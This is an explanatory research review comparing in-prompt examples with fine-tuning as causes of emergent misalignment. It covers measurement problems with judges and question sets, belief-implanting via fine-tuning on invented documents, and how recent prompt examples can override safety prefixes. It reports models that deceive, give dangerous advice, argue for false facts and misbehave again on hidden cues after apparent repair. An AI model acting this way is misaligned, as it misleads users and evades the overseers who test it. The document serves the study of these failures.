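The measured misalignment rate depends on who grades the answers, even when the model and examples are the same. Two members of Afonin's group graded 136 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro by hand and judged 26 and 27 of them misaligned, while GPT-4o counted 17. GPT-4o rarely called a good answer misaligned, but it missed over a third of the bad ones. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as their judge, and its scores correlated at only about 0.6 with human scores on 200 answers. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which changing the judge or the threshold substantially shifted the rate for the same answers.

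The rate also depends on the questions. Domingues and colleagues replaced the eight original questions with 3,202 test items on eight behaviors, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each behavior they measured the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the share of answers that show the behavior. If a model was deceptive on 60% of the items before fine-tuning and on 77% after, $\Delta$ would be 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43.

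The old rate tracks the overall amount of change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it is a poor guide to which behaviors changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Models trained on insecure code had a rate of 0% on the eight questions, but their score for discrimination rose by 0.18. So finding no effect on a few open-ended questions, whether from a prompt or from fine-tuning, doesn't rule out a change in other behaviors.

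Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable overall, and a confused answer can look like a harmful one. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift of the eight models, but it lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so they can't tell how much results vary between training runs.

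### How to compare the two routes

The misalignment rate was 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro with falsehoods in its prompt and averaged 18% for open models fine-tuned on bad financial advice. These figures can't show whether prompts spread misalignment further than fine-tuning does, because the models, the examples, their number, the questions and the judges all differed. Afonin and colleagues also wrote their examples as plain text within a single user message, whereas fine-tuning trains a model to give such answers itself.

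A fair comparison would use one open model with a long context window and sets of 16, 64 and 256 medical questions with bad answers. Researchers would put each set in the prompt as ordinary chat turns and fine-tune a copy of the model on the same set. They would repeat both steps with good answers to the same questions, as Domingues and colleagues did for fine-tuning. All versions would then answer the same new questions, some medical and some not, and the same judges would grade the answers. To avoid favoring either method, researchers should choose the prompt format and training settings using only the results on medical questions.

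This design separates size from breadth. The rise in bad medical answers over the control is the size of the change, and breadth is the share of it that reaches other subjects:

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{\text{rise in misaligned answers on other subjects}}{\text{rise in misaligned answers on medical questions}}$$

Suppose the prompt raises the rate by 40 points on medical questions and 4 points elsewhere, while fine-tuning raises it by 90 points on medical questions and 6 points elsewhere. In this hypothetical case, fine-tuning causes more harm outside medicine, but the prompt has greater breadth (4/40 = 0.10, compared with 6/90 ≈ 0.07).

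The same experiment could show whether examples in a prompt spread a change in the same way as fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model gives fewer harmful answers as questions become less similar to its training data, but found no such decline when a model was instructed to adopt an evil persona. Bad examples in a prompt may behave more like fine-tuning or more like the instruction.

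### Which changes survive a challenge?

Firmness is easier to study with facts than with advice, because a user can dispute a fact directly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. In one condition, they put the fact in the system prompt, the text that comes before the user's first message. Another model wrote 20 such prompts for each fact, and they used the most convincing one. In the other condition, they used LoRA to train Llama on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, including news articles and textbooks, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

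Both versions used the facts in related tasks. For the cake fact, the tests included programming a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The fine-tuned models did well on these tests, even though fine-tuning on a few wordings of a fact often fails when the fact is asked about in reverse. Slocum and colleagues found that variety in the training documents was a major reason the models did well.

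The difference appeared when they challenged the models, either by telling them to ignore recent training and answer from common sense or by having a second model point out contradictions in a four-turn debate. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B kept its false beliefs even when it spent up to 1,200 tokens thinking critically about a question.

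Fine-tuned beliefs were weaker when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could also identify the law as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. So a model's answer to a direct question can make its belief seem firmer than it is.

The two conditions used very different amounts of data, a single system prompt in one and 40,000 documents in the other. The instruction to answer from common sense also contradicts the system prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model has no competing instruction in its context. A prompted model that abandons a false claim after a good argument is arguably behaving correctly, because its weights still hold the true fact and it can compare the claim with that fact.

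In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested whether training can make a model treat facts in its prompt as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. Then they put new facts in the same place and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, this happened 9% of the time with the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

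Despite the 9% figure, the original model often went along with the facts, but it almost always said where they came from. After training, the model was still more likely to back down under repeated challenge than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest that how firmly a model holds to such facts depends partly on how it was trained to treat its context, although fine-tuning on each fact separately still worked better.

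Training on a single false fact was the firmer method, but it also made the models worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. The model that learned to accept facts from its prompt kept most of this ability.

### How long a change lasts

The effect of examples can fade even while they are still in the prompt. Kossen and colleagues gave models examples with normal labels followed by an equal number with flipped labels, and then tried the opposite order. In both cases, the models' predictions favored the more recent kind of labels. A user can therefore partly undo the effect of examples at the start of a conversation by adding others later. Kossen and colleagues point out that this is a weakness if a developer relies on the early part of a prompt to keep a model safe.

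The effects of fine-tuning last until someone trains the model again, and even then the old behavior may only be hidden. Domingues and colleagues describe work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some models treated to remove emergent misalignment passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when the prompt contained certain cues.
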